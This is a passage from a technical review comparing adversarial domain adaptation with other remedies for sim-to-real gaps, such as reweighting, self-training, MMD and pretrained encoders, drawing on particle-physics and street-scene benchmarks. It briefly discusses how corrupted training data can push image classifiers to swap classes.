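*Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning*, by Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2021), gives a bound that needs no such assumption:

|ε_real − m| ≤ ε_sim + D.

Here D is the distance between the simulated and real feature distributions, and m is the labelling mismatch, which is how much the probability of class 1 given the features differs on average between the domains. Training reduces both ε_sim and D, so if it succeeds, the real error must be close to m. If ε_sim is 0.02 and D is 0.03, the real error is within 0.05 of m. But m depends on the real labels, and training can raise it as easily as lower it.

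| Example, with matched features | ε_sim | D | m | ε_real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original artefact, encoder keeps A | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Undetected artefact, encoder keeps B | 0.05 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Swapped classes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Someone who could see only ε_sim and D would rank these three results in exactly the wrong order.

Mehra and colleagues illustrated the bound with clusters of points on a plane, which the encoder projects onto a line. In one arrangement, the projection that best meets the training objective places each class correctly. In another, it swaps the classes. In a third, one correct and one incorrect projection score equally well, and there is no way to tell from the data which is correct.

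Training several networks from different seeds could reveal a tie of this kind, because some networks should reach one solution and some the other. Kharuk's measure of disagreement between seeds would then be high. The measure would not reveal the undetected artefact, because every network would rely on B and give similar outputs.

### Corrupted and untrusted data

If two matches score almost equally well, a little misleading data can determine which one the network learns. Mehra and colleagues tested this by adding a small share of corrupted examples to the labelled training data. Several methods, including DANN and CDAN, then matched the wrong classes, and target accuracy fell close to zero on some digit-image tasks. The damage was usually smaller when the network had been pretrained on a large collection of other images.

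The corruption was in the labelled training data, so these results don't measure the risk from corrupted unlabelled data. But the unlabelled data also shape the encoder, because the adversary's gradient depends on them. Anyone who can choose or alter them can therefore influence which features the encoder discards. This risk matters little for a physics experiment that records its own events, but more for a classifier adapted to photographs from the web or recordings that users upload.

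Researchers who use such data should check its source and keep it out of the labelled training set unless someone has verified the labels. They should also test the adapted classifier on real examples from a source they control.

### Making two simulators agree

Physicists often estimate how wrong a simulation might be by comparing it with another one. If a classifier accepts 1,000 background events in one simulation and 1,400 in the other, they might assign an uncertainty of 400 events. Ghosh and Nachman (2021), in *A Cautionary Tale of Decorrelating Theory Uncertainties*, showed that adversarial training to make the classifier respond similarly to both simulations can reduce this estimate while leaving the true error unchanged.

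Suppose the true number of background events in this invented example is 1,300. The first simulation's number, 1,000, is then off by 300, which the uncertainty of 400 covers. If adversarial training lowers the second simulation's number to 1,200 but leaves the first at 1,000 and the true number at 1,300, the estimated uncertainty falls to 200 and no longer covers the error.

Ghosh and Nachman tested adversarial training on a classifier that separates jets produced by W bosons from ordinary jets. They trained an adversary to predict, from the classifier's score and the jet's true class, whether the simulator Pythia or Herwig had produced the jet. A third simulator, Sherpa, stood in for real data and was not used in training. They measured background rejection, the number of ordinary jets for each one that the classifier accepts, at a threshold that keeps 10% of W jets. With the adversary,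 the difference in rejection between Pythia and Herwig fell from about 40% to about 20%. The difference between Pythia and Sherpa hardly changed, and the classifier became less accurate.

The same thing happened with a continuous source of uncertainty. Calculations of particle collisions are approximate, and physicists commonly estimate the error by doubling and halving an arbitrary energy scale in the calculation. Ghosh and Nachman made a classifier for single top quarks less sensitive to one such scale. This roughly halved its background rejection and at least halved the estimated uncertainty. But when they replaced the calculation of the signal with a more precise one, the classifier's performance changed by at least about as much as it had before they reduced its sensitivity to the scale.

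Adding Sherpa to the adversary's training would not solve the problem, because another simulator could differ from all three. Ghosh and Nachman therefore advise against hiding theoretical uncertainties of this kind until physicists can express them as a complete set of independent parameters. *Beyond Scale Variations* (2024) works towards this by giving each independent source of error in a calculation its own parameter with an unknown true value.

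Hiding the difference between simulators can also remove the best evidence about the class. *Performance versus Resilience in Modern Quark-Gluon Tagging* (2022) studies classifiers that separate jets started by quarks from jets started by gluons. The most useful feature for this is the number of particles in a jet, which is also what differs most between the simulators Pythia and Herwig. The paper concludes that adversarial training between the two is "bound to fail". It proposes training on a continuous blend of the simulators instead, with the proportions as an extra input, so that physicists can vary the blend and see how much the result changes.

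The warning about uncertainties applies when both of the adversary's samples are simulated and physicists use the difference between them to estimate the error. It mostly does not apply when one of the samples is real data. In the CMS tau classifier, adaptation brought the scores on simulated data closer to those on real data, which reduced an actual error in the prediction.

Physicists should estimate the remaining uncertainty from real events that the adversary did not see in training, as CMS did for its long-lived-particle tagger. This estimate covers only the processes in the real sample. Physicists still have to rely on simulators for signals that nobody has observed, and the warning applies in full to such signals.

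### Matching each class separately

The adversary could easily detect all the wrong matches above if it could compare real class 1 with simulated class 1. The predicted class probabilities that CDAN uses can't replace this comparison, because they don't reveal a complete swap and wouldn't reveal B if the encoder passed on only B.

*Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation*, by Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023), uses several labelled source domains instead. In physics, these could be simulations with different generators or settings. The method looks for features whose distribution within each class is the same in every source domain. If B follows the class in one simulation but not in another, its distribution within each class differs between the two, and the method discards it.

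This assumes that whatever stays the same across the simulations also stays the same in reality, so training would not remove an artefact common to all of them. The experiment with Sherpa suggests that two simulators are unlikely to be enough. In the simplified model Wu and colleagues analysed, the number of source domains has to grow at least in proportion to the number of independent ways the domains can differ.

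A classifier built only on such features can be inaccurate, because the method discards anything that varies between simulations. But it can still serve as a reference. Wu and colleagues proved that if h is any classifier and h₀ is one whose predictions have the same distribution within each class in both domains, then

ε_real(h) ≥ ε_sim(h) − 2 · ε_sim(h₀) + (disagreement on real data − disagreement on simulation),

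where disagreement is the fraction of examples that h and h₀ put in different classes. Everything on the right can be calculated without real labels.

In the example with the undetected artefact, h follows B and h₀ follows A. They disagree on 18.5% of simulated examples and 50% of real ones. The increase is a clear warning sign, but the bound only shows that the real error is at least 6.5%, because A is wrong so often. If A matched the class 98% of the time, the bound would be about 44%, close to the true error of 50%. The proof assumes that class proportions are the same in both domains and that h₀ behaves the same way in both.

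Wu and colleagues also use trusted features during training, by matching them *jointly* with the new features. If the adversary always received A alongside the encoder's output, dropping A would no longer conceal B's changed relationship with A, so the encoder would have to drop B. This assumes that someone has already identified a trustworthy feature that is informative enough about the class.

Self-training instead treats the classifier's own predictions on real data as labels and continues training on them. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, tested a closely related method on a problem much like the undetected artefact. They coloured images of handwritten digits so that colour matched the digit 95% of the time in the source and was unrelated to it in the target. Self-training raised target accuracy from 82% to 91%. When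 they increased the match in the source to 97%, the initial classifier was only 72% accurate on the target, and self-training reduced this to 67%. The method therefore needs a classifier that already works fairly well on real data. The classifier in the constructed example starts at 50%, which would be too inaccurate for self-training to help.

*Label Alignment Regularization for Distribution Shift* (Imani, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adjusts the classifier and leaves the features unchanged. The method encourages predictions on the target data to vary along the directions in which those data vary most, on the assumption that the true classes do too. Two directions accounted for nearly all of the class differences between two handwritten digits, but one English text dataset needed 231. A faint signal in a detector may well lie outside the main directions, and the method would then be a poor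 choice for finding it.

### Checking against real examples

A few real labels are enough to detect the worst failures. On 20 labelled examples, a classifier that is 95% accurate would typically get 19 right, while one that guesses would get 17 or more right only about once in 800 attempts. Choosing between values of λ takes far more labels because the differences in accuracy are much smaller. The examples must be representative of the data the classifier will be used on, and they must include both classes. If signal is rare, a small random sample may not contain any.

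Real labels can sometimes also repair the classifier. Johansson and colleagues took a DANN that had become less accurate because class proportions differed between source and target, froze its encoder, and trained only a new label predictor on target labels. The repaired network did almost as well as one trained entirely on the target, so the encoder had kept the necessary information. In the example with swapped classes, the same repair would restore perfect accuracy on real data. It would fail for the undetected artefact at λ = 2, because the encoder has discarded A and no label predictor can do better than 50% with B alone.

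Physicists who can't label individual events may have an independent measurement they can use in place of labels, such as the mass peak at CLAS12 or the charge measurement in the top layer of AMS. The measurement must not be an input to the classifier, and physicists need to understand its errors.

A control sample with a different class mix can also reveal an artefact that the adversary cannot detect in the main sample. The adversary misses B only because B is on in half of the simulated examples and half of the real ones. In a control sample that contains only class 1, B would be on in 95% of the simulated examples and 50% of the real ones, and the adversary could reach 72.5% accuracy. If the adversary trained on this sample, the encoder would do best to keep only A once λ exceeded about 2.

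A pure sample of one class tests the simulation of only that class, so testing the simulation of the other class would require a separate control sample. In any control sample, the artefact must also behave the same way as it does in the data of interest.

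## How the method compares with other remedies

Adversarial training is one of several remedies for simulation errors, and it is rarely the simplest. The choice depends mostly on whether a researcher knows precisely what is wrong with the simulation, has real data, or has labels for some of that data. Direct comparisons are scarce, and many are uneven.

### Correcting the simulation or the finished classifier

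Reweighting the simulated events can replace an adversary as well as support one. The weight for an input x is

w(x) = p_real(x) / p_sim(x).

With many variables, nobody can calculate these densities directly, but a domain classifier can estimate their ratio. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of simulated and real events, an event with probability q of being real gets the weight q / (1 − q). Researchers then train an ordinary classifier on the weighted events. Like adversarial training, this method requires a real control sample and matching simulation.

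Reweighting simulated events by their inputs alone cannot change how likely each class is for a given input. In the constructed example with features A and B, the artefact B is always off in real data, so every simulated event with B on gets a weight of zero. Only 5% of the remaining events belong to class 1. A classifier trained on them assigns every event to class 0, and its accuracy on real data stays at 50%, whereas adversarial training on the same data reaches 85%. Reweighting can match that accuracy only with a separate control sample for each class. Class 1 events with B off then get a weight of 20 and the classifier learns to use A, but the other 95% of simulated class 1 events get a weight of zero. Reweighting is better suited to modest differences in a few variables, such as the momentum differences that LHCb corrected in its latest tau search.

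Correction factors, which CMS uses alongside an adversary for taus, leave the classifier unchanged and require real events of known class. If an artefact makes a classifier miss half of the real signal, a correction factor adjusts the prediction to account for the loss but does not recover the missed events, whereas an adversary might recover some of them.

### Training on many versions of the simulation

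Domain randomisation varies the simulator's settings during training, in the hope that reality falls within the range. It needs no real data, but someone has to choose what to vary. In *XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that unguided variations may not resemble the difference between simulation and reality. They trained small robots to drive, which is a control task rather than a classification task. The robots drove farther when training varied the parts of the image that mattered least to steering than when it varied the simulation at random.

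In *Towards Real-world Lens Active Alignment with Unlabeled Data via Domain Adaptation*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compare randomisation with several other remedies on a regression task from camera assembly. They trained a network to estimate, from pictures of a crosshair, how far a lens is off-centre, and tested it on 17 real lenses.

| Training data and method | Mean error (micrometres) |
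| --- | --- |
| Simulation of one ideal lens | 4.55 |
| Simulation with randomised manufacturing errors | 4.08 |
| The same, plus simulated images altered to look real | 3.14 or 2.49 |
| The same, plus random blur | 2.20 |
| The same, plus an adversary and a feature-matching loss | 2.03 |
| Labelled images from three real lenses | 1.85 |

The paper gives two figures for the third row, from different comparisons. Randomising the manufacturing errors helped a little. Random blur also helped a little, probably because vibration blurs the real images too. Random noise, compression artefacts and masking slightly increased the error, which supports the point that variations should resemble the actual difference between simulated and real images.

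The last step, which includes the adversary, reduced the error by only 0.17 micrometres. Li and colleagues also chose the weights of its two losses by the error on the labelled test lenses, which biases the result in the method's favour. Most of the weights they tried within a fairly wide range gave an error below 2.20 micrometres, so this selection alone is unlikely to explain the gain. The earlier steps also involved an adversary, because the network that altered the images had its own, as in SimGAN.

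Training on slightly perturbed inputs, which CMS uses for jets, also needs no real data. In its simplest form, each training input x becomes

x′ = x + ε · sign(∂L/∂x),

where ε sets the size of the change. The classifier learns not to depend heavily on small changes in any input. This suits small errors spread over many variables, but a small ε would not protect against an artefact like B, which changes from on to off. Physicists have compared such training with ordinary training, but a controlled comparison with a domain adversary on real jets still seems to be missing.

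The review *Dealing with Nuisance Parameters using Machine Learning in High Energy Physics* (2020) describes a comparison of adversarial training with two related methods. The first trains the classifier on simulations with a range of settings, and the second penalises changes in the classifier's score when a setting changes. Adversarial training had only a minor advantage over the first method, and the result was inconclusive.

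### Giving the classifier the simulator's setting

If the uncertainty comes from a known setting z, such as an energy calibration, researchers can give z to the classifier as an extra input and train it on simulations with many values of z. When they analyse real data, they fit z together with the quantity they want to measure, and the classifier's scores change as z changes. This requires a simulation that can vary z, but no real data for training.

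*Uncertainty Aware Learning for High Energy Physics* (Ghosh, Nachman and Whiteson, 2021) uses two classes of points on a plane to illustrate the advantage of giving a classifier the uncertain parameter z. The signal is centred at (cos z, sin z) and the background at (−cos z, −sin z), so changing z rotates both around the origin. A classifier trained at z = 45° separates the classes along a line at that angle. If the true z is 90°, it uses only cos 45°, or 71%, of the distance between them. Its AUC falls from 0.978 to 0.924, while the classifier that receives the correct z stays at 0.978. An adversary that hid z completely would remove all the useful information, because the best direction for separating the classes depends on z.

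A further test used simulated Higgs bosons decaying to taus, with the tau energy scale as z. The classifier that received z gave the most precise measurement, or tied for it, at all three values of z tested. Adversarial training and training on a range of settings were slightly worse even when z had its nominal value.

The ordinary classifier had layers of 512 nodes, the adversarially trained one had layers of 64, and the classifier that received z had two networks with layers of 64. For the points on a plane, Ghosh and colleagues did little tuning of the adversary beyond its strength. Still, the rotating classes show an advantage that tuning could not remove. The method's main limitation is that the error must correspond to a setting someone can vary, so it can't correct for an unknown detector fault.

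### Matching features without an adversary

Researchers can replace the adversary with a fixed formula for the distance between simulated and real features. The data requirements are the same as for a DANN. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which also serves as a two-sample test, compares pairs of feature vectors:

MMD² = mean k(sim, sim′) + mean k(real, real′) − 2 · mean k(sim, real).

The function k measures similarity, often as k(z, z′) = exp(−γ · |z − z′|²). If the two samples have the same distribution, the three averages are equal and MMD is zero. Methods based on optimal transport use the Wasserstein distance instead.

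With a fixed distance, two networks are no longer trained against each other, but the kernel parameter γ must still be chosen carefully. If all simulated features equal 0 and all real ones equal 3, then with γ = 1 the slope of MMD² with respect to the real features' position is about 0.0015, so training barely moves them. With γ = 0.1, the slope is about 0.49. Kharuk therefore summed kernels with γ = 0.1, 1 and 10.

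*Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?* (Elsemüller, Pratz and colleagues, 2025) tested MMD and a DANN on networks that infer a simulator's parameters from data. These networks output a probability distribution over the parameters, starting from a prior, the distribution assumed in the simulation. Both methods helped when the real data contained noise or other effects missing from the simulation, but they could fail when the prior was wrong, which is the equivalent of label shift. As λ rises, the network ignores more of the evidence that conflicts with the simulation, and its output moves towards the prior.

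Choosing a different distance therefore does not avoid the problem of unequal class proportions. The bound that Le and colleagues proved for the Wasserstein distance also shows this. An earlier study suggested that MMD could cope with a shifted prior, but it tested only one observed dataset, and Elsemüller and colleagues could not reproduce the result. They also note that a DANN has more settings to choose than MMD and can be unstable.

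*Information-Preserving Domain Transfer with Unlabeled Data in Misspecified Simulation-Based Inference* (Jang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on four tasks, using the same inference network within each task and five training runs per method. In two tasks, the "real" data were also simulated, one set from an epidemic with delayed weekend reporting and the other from a pendulum with friction that the training simulation lacked. The other two used measurements from a physical wind tunnel and a physical light tunnel. The table gives the root mean squared error of the estimated parameters.

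| Task | No adaptation | MMD | DANN | SPIN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epidemic | 0.059 | 0.058 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| Pendulum | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Wind tunnel | 7.8 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Light tunnel | 66 | 58 | 48 | 35 |

The ranking of MMD and the DANN changes with the task. MMD's small leads on the pendulum and wind tunnel are well within the variation between runs, but the DANN's lead on the light tunnel is more convincing. Whether adaptation appears to help also depends on the measure. On the pendulum, both methods reduced the error, but on average the network gave the true parameters a lower probability density than without adaptation, although this varied enormously between runs.

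Jang and colleagues' method, SPIN, did as well or better on every task except the epidemic, where the simulation was already nearly right. It also uses adversaries, but applies them to the inputs. One generator makes simulated observations look real and another makes real ones look simulated. Training sends each simulated observation through both and penalises the generators if the known parameters become harder to infer. Removing this penalty raised the error from 0.29 to 0.34 on the pendulum and from 35 to 40 on the light tunnel. In the wind tunnel, removing it hardly changed the error, but the network gave the true parameter a much lower probability density.

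### Self-training and synthetic street scenes

The simplest version of self-training trains a network on simulation, uses it to label the real examples once, and trains a new network on both sets. Newer versions update the labels continually with a second network, the teacher, whose weights are a moving average of the first network's:

teacher ← α · teacher + (1 − α) · student.

Training gives less weight to labels the teacher assigns with low confidence. Like a DANN, self-training needs only labelled simulation and unlabelled real data, but it can reinforce mistakes if the first network is too inaccurate.

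Researchers have most often compared these methods on street scenes, using networks that assign a class to every pixel. The simulated data usually come from GTA5, a set of about 25,000 images from a video game, and the real data from Cityscapes, a set of photographs from European cities. The usual score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). To compute it, researchers divide the number of pixels that belong to a class in both the prediction and the true labels by the number that belong to it in either, then average the results over all classes.

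Self-training's early lead over adversarial methods was small when the source was SYNTHIA, another synthetic dataset, and larger when it was GTA5. For SYNTHIA, *Contrastive Learning and Self-Training for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Semantic Segmentation* (2021) lists 46.7 and 48.0 for two adversarial methods and 48.9 for a self-training method. For GTA5, *Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation by Optimal Transport* (2023) reports 44.3 for its own method, which is higher than all the adversarial methods in its comparison. Those methods used the same type of network and pretrained encoder. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), using the same type of network, had already reported 48.6 for an existing self-training method and 49.9 for its own.

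Adversarial training and self-training can also work together. In *Differential Treatment for Stuff and Things* (2020), the score on SYNTHIA was 38.6 without adaptation. An adversary and altered source images raised it to 46.0, another feature-matching step to 47.1, and self-training to 52.1. The adversary contributed more than self-training here, and probably also made the labels for self-training more accurate.

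Later self-training scores are much higher, but the encoders also changed. *DAFormer* (2021) introduced a Transformer encoder and three changes to training. It scored 68.3 on GTA5 to Cityscapes according to *PiPa* (2022), which raised the score to 71.7. Comparing these figures with the adversarial score of 44.3 would greatly exaggerate self-training's advantage over an adversary. Many of these papers report results on the same 500 labelled Cityscapes images, so it is hard to rule out that researchers tuned their methods to those images.

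### Large pretrained encoders

Researchers can also take a large encoder that has learned general features from a huge collection of real images and train it on labelled simulation, with or without adaptation. This has greatly improved results on street scenes. *Adversarial Learning and Self-Teaching Techniques for Domain Adaptation in Semantic Segmentation* (2019) reported a score of 27.9 on GTA5 to Cityscapes without adaptation, and 33.3 with an adversary and self-training combined. *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?* (Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman, 2025) reported 71.8 without adaptation, using DINOv2, an encoder pretrained on unlabelled images.

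They then measured how much modern self-training still added, with the same encoder in every case:

| Labelled training data | No adaptation | Self-training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GTA5 | 71.8 | 79.8 |
| GTA5, SYNTHIA and SynScapes | 75.9 | 80.8 |
| GTA5, SYNTHIA and UrbanSyn | 79.7 | 81.5 |
| Three real datasets from other places | 83.0 | 82.7 |

When the network was trained only on GTA5, adding two more synthetic datasets helped about as much as self-training. Self-training helped less once the training data were more varied, and it added nothing when they were varied real data. It still protected against a poor choice of synthetic data. Replacing UrbanSyn with SynScapes lowered the unadapted network's score by 3.8 points but the adapted network's by only 0.7. The simplest form of self-training, which labels the real images once, reached only 73.6 with GTA5.

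None of these comparisons tests a gradient-reversal adversary with DINOv2, so the size of its disadvantage with a modern encoder is unknown. Methods designed for older encoders don't always work with newer ones. Englert and Dubbelman (2025) report in *VFM-UDA++* that a common loss for keeping a network close to its pretrained features reduced accuracy with the newer encoders until they modified the loss.

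Three papers from 2026 continue in the same direction. *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* uses two pretrained encoders and no target data. *Dual-Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* uses SAM, a large pretrained model that outlines objects. *MC-PanDA++* reports significant further gains from adding more realistic synthetic images to its adaptation method. A plain feature-level adversary is no longer a competitive first choice on this benchmark.

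These results may not transfer to particle detectors, which have no equivalent of DINOv2's very large image collection. Learning features from the experiment's own unlabelled data may not make up for this. When Kharuk trained the air-shower network to rebuild both simulated and real events while it adapted, the error on the energy spectrum rose by 10–30%. Rebuilding the events trained the network on the appearance of real showers but not on their energies.

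### Labelling a few real examples

A small number of real labels can help more than any adaptation method. Englert and colleagues labelled 186 Cityscapes images, a sixteenth of the training set. Fine-tuning the unadapted network on them scored 83.0, better than the best score without real labels. Combining these labels with self-training scored 85.1, the same as training on all 2,975 labels. A related method scored 83.5 with the 186 labels and unlabelled Cityscapes images, without synthetic images.

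Labelled real data has to cover the range of real conditions. In the lens study, a network trained only on widely spaced positions of one real lens had an error of 20.5 micrometres, five times that of the network trained on simulation. Labelling positions five times closer together reduced the error to 2.3 micrometres but took far longer. Li and colleagues estimate that their adaptation method saved 98.7% of the time needed to collect densely labelled data from three lenses.

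Choosing which examples to label may also help. *TC-ADA* (2026) selects street scenes for labelling in a single round and trains only small additions to a frozen pretrained encoder. In a search for a rare particle, however, it may be impossible to label even a well-chosen set of events.

### Which remedy to try first

| Situation | First choice | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The error is a known simulator setting | Give the setting to the classifier | The classifier can use the best rule for each value |
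| A few variables have slightly wrong distributions | Reweight the simulation | It is simple and discards no features |
| The classifier works on real data, but its efficiency is slightly wrong | Correction factors | Real events of known class measure the error directly |
| No real data exist yet | Randomise the simulator's settings | It needs only a realistic range of conditions |
| The inputs are ordinary photographs | A large pretrained encoder, then self-training | This combination leads by a wide margin on street scenes |
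| People can label a few representative real examples | Train on simulation, then on the labels | A few labels can nearly close the remaining gap |
| The errors are unknown, real data have no labels, and a matched control sample exists | A DANN or MMD | Neither is consistently better, so it is worth trying both |
| The same, but class proportions differ or are uncertain | A DANN with reweighted simulation | Plain matching, with or without an adversary, can distort the predictions |
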